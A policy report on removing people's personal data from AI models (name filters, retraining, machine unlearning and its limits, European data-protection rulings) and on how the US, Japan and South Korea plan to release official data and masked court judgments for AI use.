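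It is harder to filter a person out of training data than a subject with its own vocabulary. A Dutch user asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train its models. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI explained that its training data have no index linking text to people. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about the user. OpenAI searched for the user's email address, found nothing, and agreed to filter the user's verified data out of future training.

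An email address is easy to search for because it belongs to one person, but court dockets and newspaper reports rarely contain one. They contain names, and many men are called Luis Ortega. If 200 of them appear in the corpus, a filter that removes all text containing the name will delete text about the 199 who are unconnected to the case. A filter that also requires the words "stealing a car" will miss an article that uses the words "took a neighbour's Honda" instead.

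The undertaking also covered only future training. The Irish regulator closed the case because the user did not reply to its last message, and the record contains no decision on whether OpenAI should have done anything about the models it was already running.

### Blocking a name

After a model is trained, its developer can add a filter that stops any answer containing a blocked name from reaching the user. The filter takes effect within minutes and costs almost nothing, which makes it attractive when strangers are reading in a chatbot's answers that someone killed his children.

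Blocking names in a model's output is a crude solution, because it affects everyone with the name and blocks accurate information along with false claims. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT had also described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted briber, when he had in fact reported the bribery. It later stopped writing his name, which prevented it from repeating the false conviction but also kept users from asking about his work as mayor.

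OpenAI refused an earlier request from a public figure to correct false personal information, saying it could not block the error without blocking everything else about the person, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*. noyb complained about the refusal in April 2024. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, that case also went to Ireland and was still pending after 19 months.

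A narrower filter could use a second model to check answers about Ortega and block only those that mention a conviction. This would cause fewer problems for people who share his name, but the developer would have to keep a record of the expunged conviction to know what to suppress. The filter also isn't part of the model's weights, so if the developer releases them, anyone who runs the model on their own computer gets the unfiltered version.

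### Training again from the start

Retraining a model from scratch removes a record completely, provided the developer has found every copy in the training data. Meta reported using about 6.4 million processor hours to train the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, repeating the run would cost about $13 million, so a court is unlikely to order it over a single record of a car theft.

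But developers replace their models often, so leaving Ortega out of the next one costs little extra. They could collect deletion requests and apply them all at each new training run. He would then wait months, and anyone who had downloaded the old model would still have it. This seems a reasonable compromise for a minor conviction but is a poor one for a witness whose address has leaked.

### Machine unlearning

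Machine unlearning is meant to avoid both the cost and the wait. It alters a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never trained on them.

One common method runs training partly in reverse. To unlearn Ortega's conviction, the developer takes the texts that mention it and adjusts the weights to make their words *less* probable. At the same time it continues ordinary training on other texts, so that the model doesn't lose its general abilities. The procedure minimises

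*L*<sub>keep</sub> − *λ* · *L*<sub>forget</sub>

where *L*<sub>keep</sub> is the average penalty for wrong predictions on the texts to keep, *L*<sub>forget</sub> is the penalty on the texts to forget, and *λ* sets how strongly the developer pushes. If the model gave the word "stealing" a probability of 0.6 after "Luis Ortega was convicted of", its penalty was about 0.5. Once unlearning has pushed the probability down to 0.001, the penalty is 6.9. With a small *λ* the fact survives, and with a large one the model may also lose what it knew about other car thieves, or about grammar.

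A model that assigns a low probability to these texts may still hold the fact and have only learned not to use it in reply to that kind of question. Researchers test for this by trying to recover the fact, and they often succeed. Deeb and Roger took models that had unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models then answered questions about the other facts in the set with 88 percent of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

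Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that compressing a model can undo much of the unlearning. People who run models on small computers often store each weight in four bits, which allows only 16 values. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities, models retained about 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after compression. The likely reason is that these methods change each weight very little. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, a weight that unlearning has moved from 0.42 to 0.43 is rounded to 0.4, just as it would have been without unlearning.

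This can happen without anyone trying to recover the information, which is worrying for models whose weights are public. The results are less worrying for a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers, because users can't retrain or compress it. They can still reword their questions, but unlearning combined with an output filter should stop most casual searches for Ortega's past.

Unlearning helps even less with invented crimes. In Ortega's case, the developer can at least look for the texts that mention his conviction. No such text exists for Holmen, so the developer would have to train the model to respond that it has no information about him. This is close to what noyb means by fine-tuning, and it would be better to train the model to respond this way about every private person than to wait for each of them to complain.

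### Rectification and erasure

European law gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in many situations, to have personal data erased. Companies must also take every reasonable step to keep the data accurate. These rules work well enough for a customer database, where an employee can open a record and change a date of birth.

Developers reply that a model is not a database of facts, so no one can look up a person's entry and correct it. OpenAI also warns users that answers may be wrong. Hamburg's data protection authority largely accepted the first point in July 2024. It took the view that language models do not store personal data, so people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

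The technical description is right, but it doesn't settle the matter. A regional court in Munich considered a similar argument in a copyright case. In November 2025 it ruled that OpenAI's models had memorized well-known German song lyrics and that this infringed copyright, according to Heuking's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025). If a model can contain song lyrics, it can also contain a sentence about a conviction. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* lists the decision as under appeal.

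Most regulators have focused on what the models output. In 2024 a taskforce of European authorities accepted that the purpose of training ChatGPT is not necessarily to provide accurate facts, but insisted that the accuracy principle still applies. The taskforce considered OpenAI's warnings to users useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024, and its findings included a breach of that principle (Chiara, 2025). OpenAI said it would appeal.

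Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) raises the prior question of whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all. Its answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual, which seems a sensible distinction. A limerick about Holmen as a pirate would mislead nobody, but the answer he received included a date, a place and a prison sentence. Holmen was most afraid that somebody "could read this output and believe it is true".

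The authorities have given less guidance on remedies. Germany's data protection authorities jointly advised in May 2024 that filtering out an answer does not generally count as erasure, because the data may still be in the model, though they thought filters could help to protect people. The European Data Protection Board's opinion of December 2024 allows regulators to order the deletion of an entire model if its developer trained it unlawfully and no milder measure would be enough. Neither document explains what a developer must do for an individual whose conviction is outdated.

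Courts can avoid this problem by leaving the weights out of their orders. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) ordered a search engine operator to refrain from violations against a publishing house, under threat of a fine or imprisonment. The publisher had brought the case over AI-generated answers in the search engine. Under such an order, the operator decides how to comply and could change the model, the search results or the filter. This was a preliminary injunction, which is much faster than waiting for a regulator, though a private person would have to find and pay a lawyer.

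In a 2019 case against the French regulator CNIL, the EU's highest court held that a search engine may sometimes have to remove links to old reports of criminal proceedings if the person asks, even if the reports were once accurate. If it may keep the links, it must at least arrange the results to reflect the current legal position, with the latest outcome first. A chatbot could follow the same rule by looking up the outcome of a case before answering a question about someone's criminal past. That would work for an acquittal on appeal, because the judgment is public. After an expungement there is nothing to look up, so the safest answer about a private person like Ortega would be not to discuss convictions at all.

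## Official releases prepared for AI in the United States, Japan and South Korea

The United States, Japan and South Korea have all made plans for AI developers to use official data. The American plan aims to make chatbots more accurate. The Japanese and South Korean plans cover court judgments, and so involve the people in them. A court that erases a conviction can't remove it from models already trained on it. The important choices therefore come before release, when a government can still decide who gets a copy, who removes the names and how corrections reach people who hold the data.

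### American guidance on AI-ready data

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025) advises bureaus that publish census figures, weather records, patents and trade statistics. A working group under the Census Bureau's chief scientist wrote it. The group found that AI developers use the department's data to train, fine-tune and test models, and to look up answers while a user waits. It wanted chatbots to answer a question about the population of Suitland, Maryland, with the official number and its source. Chatbots had not done this reliably, and slides that the department prepared while planning the guidance include wrong answers that ChatGPT and Google's Bard took from secondary sources in 2023.

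US law already required agencies to publish data in machine-readable formats, but software also needs information about what the numbers mean. For example, a table might list three household incomes as 50,000, 60,000 and −999, where −999 marks a missing answer. Software that treats −999 as an income calculates an average of about 36,300 instead of 55,000. The guidance covers such problems under five topics.

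| Topic | What bureaus should do |
|---|---|
| Documentation | Explain each dataset, give it a permanent identifier, and update the explanation with every release |
| Formats | Describe every column, mark missing values in a standard way, and offer raw as well as processed data where possible |
| Distribution | Offer downloads and a programming interface, and keep websites easy to crawl |
| Licences | State permissions in a form that software can read, and add a robots.txt file |
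| Integrity | State how good the data are, build tests for AI systems, and work with developers so that official figures take priority |

None of the 10 guidelines or 32 best practices in the summary mentions privacy. This is understandable, since the guidance covers data that a bureau has already decided to publish, and much of it is about weather or trade. But permanent identifiers and well-described columns also make it easier to match one dataset with another. A table that was safe enough when few people could work with it may need another privacy review, and the guidance would have been a good place to recommend one.

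The guidance was never legally binding. The U.S. Department of Commerce published it on 16 January 2025, four days before a new administration took office, and called it a first version. It was still on the department's website in December 2025, and the department does not appear to have withdrawn it or issued a second version. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that plans for future work include digital signatures, which would let users check that nobody had altered a file. The department's 2026 ban on statistical noise concerns how bureaus protect their figures, not how they describe them.

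### Japan's law on civil judgments

Japanese courts issue about 200,000 civil judgments a year, but people use only a few percent of them, according to 法務省's *民事判決情報データベース化検討会報告書の概要* (2024), the Ministry of Justice's summary of an expert panel's report. 国立情報学研究所's *提供中の「日本の判例HTMLデータ」を更新しました* (2026), a notice from the National Institute of Informatics, describes a dataset of 67,313 published judgments that researchers can already get. The dataset goes back to 1947, but its total equals only about four months of civil judgments.

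On 23 May 2025, Japan's parliament passed a law to supply judgments in bulk. Japanese Law Translation has published a tentative English translation, the *Act to Promote the Utilization of Electronic Civil Court Information* (2025).

1. The Supreme Court gives electronic judgments from civil and administrative cases to a single non-profit body, which the justice minister designates and supervises. It leaves out any parts that the law closes to public inspection.
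2. The non-profit replaces or deletes names, birth dates and other identifying details. Judges' names may stay.
3. Anyone who signs a contract and pays can get the masked judgments. The non-profit may refuse only if the applicant lied or otherwise acted wrongfully in applying, or for another reason listed in the ministry's rules.

In answers drafted for parliament, the Ministry of Justice (2025) said it wanted a single body to run the database because with several, there would be more copies of the original names that could leak, and a litigant who found a mistake would have to ask each body to correct it. A non-profit should also keep fees low. The ministry decided against running the database itself, partly because the state is a party to some of the cases and people might not trust it to mask them fairly. That is a good reason, and it applies to any government that edits records of its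 own disputes.

The act requires masking that prevents readers from identifying someone unless they compare the judgment with other information. This is pseudonymization, and the ministry acknowledges that such comparisons may identify people. Litigants can therefore ask for extra masking, since they know best which details would identify them. The expert panel suggested accepting these requests before a judgment is released. Early requests would be much more effective, because copies already distributed can't be recalled.

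The non-profit has much stricter duties than its buyers. It may not try to re-identify anyone, and its staff face up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 yen, or both, if they pass on or misappropriate the unmasked details for illicit gain. The act contains no matching ban for buyers, but 法務省's *民事裁判情報の活用の促進に関する基本的な方針* (2026), the ministry's basic policy under the act, requires their contracts to prohibit improper use. Those contracts do not bind a third party whose crawler copies the judgments from a buyer's website.

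The same policy requires the non-profit to correct any missed name promptly and to publish a complaints procedure. Neither the act nor the policy requires buyers to replace the copies they already have, so the contracts would need to require this.

The act doesn't mention AI, but its drafters had it in mind. *民事裁判情報の活用の促進に関する法律の概要と実務への影響* (Okubo and Ishida, 2025), written by a judge and a ministry official, includes machine learning among the new uses for judgments. The expert panel also wanted to support AI that helps people resolve disputes. Under the basic policy, customers will get machine-readable text that they can use freely, including by new digital methods. Unlike Britain's licence for computational analysis, the act doesn't require each customer to get approval for a stated purpose. A developer of a general-purpose model could probably buy the data, unless the contract or the ministry's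 rules exclude it.

Part of the act took effect on 15 January 2026. The ministry invited non-profits to apply between 27 January and 5 March, according to its instructions for applicants (法務省, *民事裁判情報管理提供機関の指定公募要領*, 2026). The provisions on supplying judgments must take effect by the end of May 2027.

### South Korea's courts and AI training

South Korean court officials must hide names and other personal details before anyone views or copies a judgment. Much of this work is manual, which delays publication. In late July 2025, the Judicial Artificial Intelligence Committee, which advises the head of the courts' administration, recommended wider access to judgments for AI training, according to MLex's *South Korean judicial panel urges broader access to court data for AI* (2025). Another advisory panel had been more cautious in January. It wanted the courts to develop their own models because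 this would protect trial data better, according to MLex's *Let's build own AI models for courts, South Korea panel advises* (2025).

The steps reported since then mostly follow the January advice. The courts' administration has introduced its own AI platform for legal research and trial management, according to The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts*. 홍 (2026) reported in *대법, 'AI 지능형 판결문 검색 시스템' 개발 추진…국민 사법 접근성 강화* that the Supreme Court announced plans in June 2026 for a public search system that will find lower-court judgments from questions in everyday language. Such a system would let the public find judgments without giving anyone a bulk copy.

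The largest project covers much more than published judgments. In July 2025 the courts' administration signed a four-year contract worth about 14.5 billion won with a private consortium. Under the plan, the contractor will prepare 7,243,781 litigation documents, including complaints and written arguments, for AI search and training. The plan also covers more than 400 hours of courtroom recordings and transcripts, and a tool that extracts a particular person's address and contact details from case files.

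In October, *법원 AI 예산 108억원 편성하고도 집행 0원* (최, 2026) reported findings from the office of Kim Dong-a, a member of parliament, that the administration had carried out no separate privacy assessment for this project. It relied on a 2022 assessment of its electronic litigation system, which had found no problems. Kim's office argues that court rules require a new assessment when a system changes, and that the administration has not published its rules for destroying the data afterwards. The criticism seems fair, because an assessment of a system that stores complaints can't cover the risk that a model will memorize them.

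### How well Thunder-DeID finds names

Better software could reduce the work of masking. In *Thunder-DeID*, Hahm, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a masking system at Seoul National University. They couldn't legally get unmasked judgments, so they started with 6,700 published ones, in which officials had already replaced names with letters. Seventeen annotators labelled what each letter stood for, and software replaced the letters with realistic values. In "Defendant A was at B bank", for example, it replaced "A" with a Korean name and "B" with the name of a real bank. The researchers then trained models to find these values and tested them on 671 judgments.

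Their largest model found 98.6 percent of the tokens that needed masking, and 97.6 percent of the tokens it flagged did need it, for an F1 score of 98.1 percent. When a model also had to sort each item into one of 729 types, the best F1 score was 91.1 percent. Mistakes about type matter less for privacy. One model labeled a buffet restaurant as a machinery company, for instance, but masking would still have hidden its name. Putting new names into the judgments on every pass through the training data raised the largest model's recall from 96.8 to 98.6 percent, probably because the model had to learn from the surrounding words instead of particular names.

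The courts' existing rule-based tool has a reported accuracy of only 8 to 15 percent. Hahm and colleagues don't explain how the courts measured this, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Thunder-DeID's, although the gap is very large. The bigger uncertainty is how well Thunder-DeID would work on original documents, which may contain nicknames and spelling mistakes missing from its lists of realistic values. Like the Swiss tests, this one treats anything that officials left unmasked as harmless.

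Koreans also disagree about what to mask in court judgments. At a conference on 27 May 2026, Judge Lee Jeonghyun proposed publishing company names in full, partly to make judgments more useful for AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Judicial Policy Institute Proposes Abolishing Judgment Viewing Fees and Disclosing Corporate Names*. Judge Kim Jaenam replied that a company's name can immediately reveal who runs it. A French example in *Online publication of court records* (2020) supports Kim's point. A Paris court named the football club Real Madrid in full but masked its players as "Zinedine Z." and "David B.", whom many football fans could still have identified.

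### Comparing the three designs

| | US Commerce guidance | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text or extracts | Whole datasets, raw and processed | Full masked judgments | Full masked judgments for a fee, with a free preview of about 1,000 characters |
| Open download or approved users | Open download | Anyone who pays and signs a contract | Paid viewing for the public, and a contractor for the courts' own AI |
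| Who redacts | The bureau that publishes the data | One non-profit | Court officials |
| Is training named as a use? | Yes | Not in the act, but officials mention it | Yes, in the 2025 recommendation and the courts' project |
| How corrections reach users | New versions, which users must fetch | The non-profit corrects its database, and contracts could make buyers update | No published rule for training copies, according to Kim's office |

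Japan has the best arrangement for corrections because the body that fixes a mistake also knows every direct buyer. But that body also holds all the original names, so one break-in could expose everybody. The American approach suits rainfall tables but would be reckless for judgments, because the department can't tell who needs a correction. South Korea keeps its most sensitive files closest to the courts. This limits the number of copies but makes the missing privacy assessment more serious, because outsiders can't see how the project handles the files.

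### A release of 100,000 family-court judgments

Family cases are hard for any of these designs to handle. The Japanese panel's plan lists summary, district, high and supreme courts as sources, but not family courts. Thunder-DeID's data contain no family cases either, so the error rate below may be an underestimate.

Suppose a country wants to release 100,000 judgments about divorce and custody. Each contains seven names to mask, close to the average of 7.2 masked items in the Thunder-DeID data. Software misses 1.4 percent of them, which leaves 9,800 names unmasked. If the misses are independent, about 9,400 judgments contain at least one unmasked name. Clerks then check every judgment and catch nine in ten of the missed names, so 980 remain, nearly all in different judgments.

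Even a small error rate matters when removing names from records, because a single missed name can expose a whole family. In *Towards De-identification of Legal Texts*, Garat and Wonsever (2019) tried older tools on Uruguayan court documents and found that they missed at least one name in 84 percent of the documents.

The court could release the judgments in three ways. It could let anyone download them, and 5,000 people would do so in the first year. It could license them to 20 companies. Or it could keep the only copy in a secure facility, a computer system where approved users can analyse the text but can't take it away.

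During that year, families report 200 of the missed names, and the court corrects its file. One in ten open downloaders and 19 of the 20 licensees replace their old copies. Each licensee has a 2 percent chance of leaking the file within the year, as does the facility.

| | Open download | Licensed access | Secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside copies of the file | 5,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Outside copies of missed names, before corrections | 4.9 million | 19,600 | 0 |
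| Outside files that still contain the 200 corrected names | 4,500 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of a leak to the public within a year | Already public | 33% | 2% |

Licensing reduces the number of copies by a factor of 250. But if each of 20 licensees has a 2% chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about a third. After a leak, the families are hardly better off than under open download. A court should therefore consider the number of licensees as well as the terms they sign.

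The 2 percent for the facility may be optimistic. 정 (2026), in *[단독]법원 해킹 시도 올해만 24만건…보안예산 10억원 '늑장 발주'로 날렸다*, reports about 240,000 attempts to hack South Korea's court network in 2026. A North Korean hack had already caused a large leak, yet the courts' administration ordered security equipment too late to spend the 1 billion won set aside for it.

The licence could require tests for the 200 names on models that licensees have already trained. A secure facility could run such tests before allowing a model to be taken out, but it would have no technical control over the model afterwards.

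Details other than names can also identify a family. If 2 percent of the judgments, or 2,000, described a family so precisely that a neighbour or colleague would recognise it with every name masked, that would be about twice the number of judgments with a missed name. *C-QIRF* proposes a way to review such details in Korean divorce judgments, rating the phrases that remain after masking on a scale from 0 to 3. The scale helps reviewers make consistent decisions, but it doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to identify the family.

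A court could use these ratings for tiered access, offering different versions of the data to different users. It might publish statistics openly, license the ordinary judgments, and keep the most recognisable ones in the facility. If reviewers found 80 percent of the 2,000 recognisable judgments, 1,600 would go to the facility and the other 400 would be licensed by mistake.

A secure facility would in practice keep the judgments out of general-purpose pretraining. If each judgment averages 3,000 tokens, 100,000 judgments contain 300 million tokens, or 0.002 percent of the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3. No developer would move an entire training run into a court's computer system for so little data. The facility would still be useful for research, testing existing models and training small legal models.

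### Does restricted access favour large firms?

Restrictions on access to records can protect businesses as well as families. Companies such as LBox already sell South Korean law firms lower-court judgments that the courts don't publish, and most lawyers pay tens of thousands of won a month for search services, according to *Judgments are Money*, an article on the Korean business news site 비즈한국. The Korean Bar Association wants lawyers to get wider access before the public does, because it expects personal data to leak even from masked judgments. Start-ups want the judgments open to everyone.

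The bar's worry about leaks is justified, but lawyers would also benefit from a delay in competition from AI tools that draft complaints without them. Giving only lawyers access would not protect people very well either, because a lawyer's clients include the former spouses and business rivals who are most likely to recognise somebody in a masked judgment.

Japan gives lawyers no such priority, but its fees could have a similar effect. The ministry expects direct customers to pay for the whole database, because a system for selling single judgments would push up fees. It plans to let the non-profit refuse requests for single judgments and expects individuals to use commercial databases instead. Fees have to cover the non-profit's costs, so if it spent 400 million yen a year and had 20 customers, each would pay 20 million yen. That would probably be too much for a local newspaper or a two-person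 start-up, though a legal publisher could afford it.

Masking can also weaken public scrutiny, whoever has access. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (참여연대), a South Korean civic group, has campaigned for an unmasked judgment in an insurrection case. It argues that most of the people involved were public officials, whose conduct in office isn't part of their private lives. This is a strong argument for an exception, but it doesn't apply to the parents in a custody case.

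The best reply to the objection is that a court can treat reading one judgment differently from copying 100,000. Judge Lee suggested ending South Korea's viewing fee or charging only for use above 100 views a month. The second option would let citizens read for free and make bulk copying expensive. Judge Kim feared that free viewing would leave large amounts of data open to misuse, and that people would use AI analysis to pick the most favourable court. A fee does little to stop rich people from doing either.

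Free viewing helps a citizen who wants to read a particular case, but not a reporter who needs thousands of judgments to find out whether one court decides custody differently from the others. Cheap access to a secure facility would help the reporter, provided that the court can't reject a project because it dislikes the question. Japan's rule against refusing customers without a listed reason would be a good one to copy.
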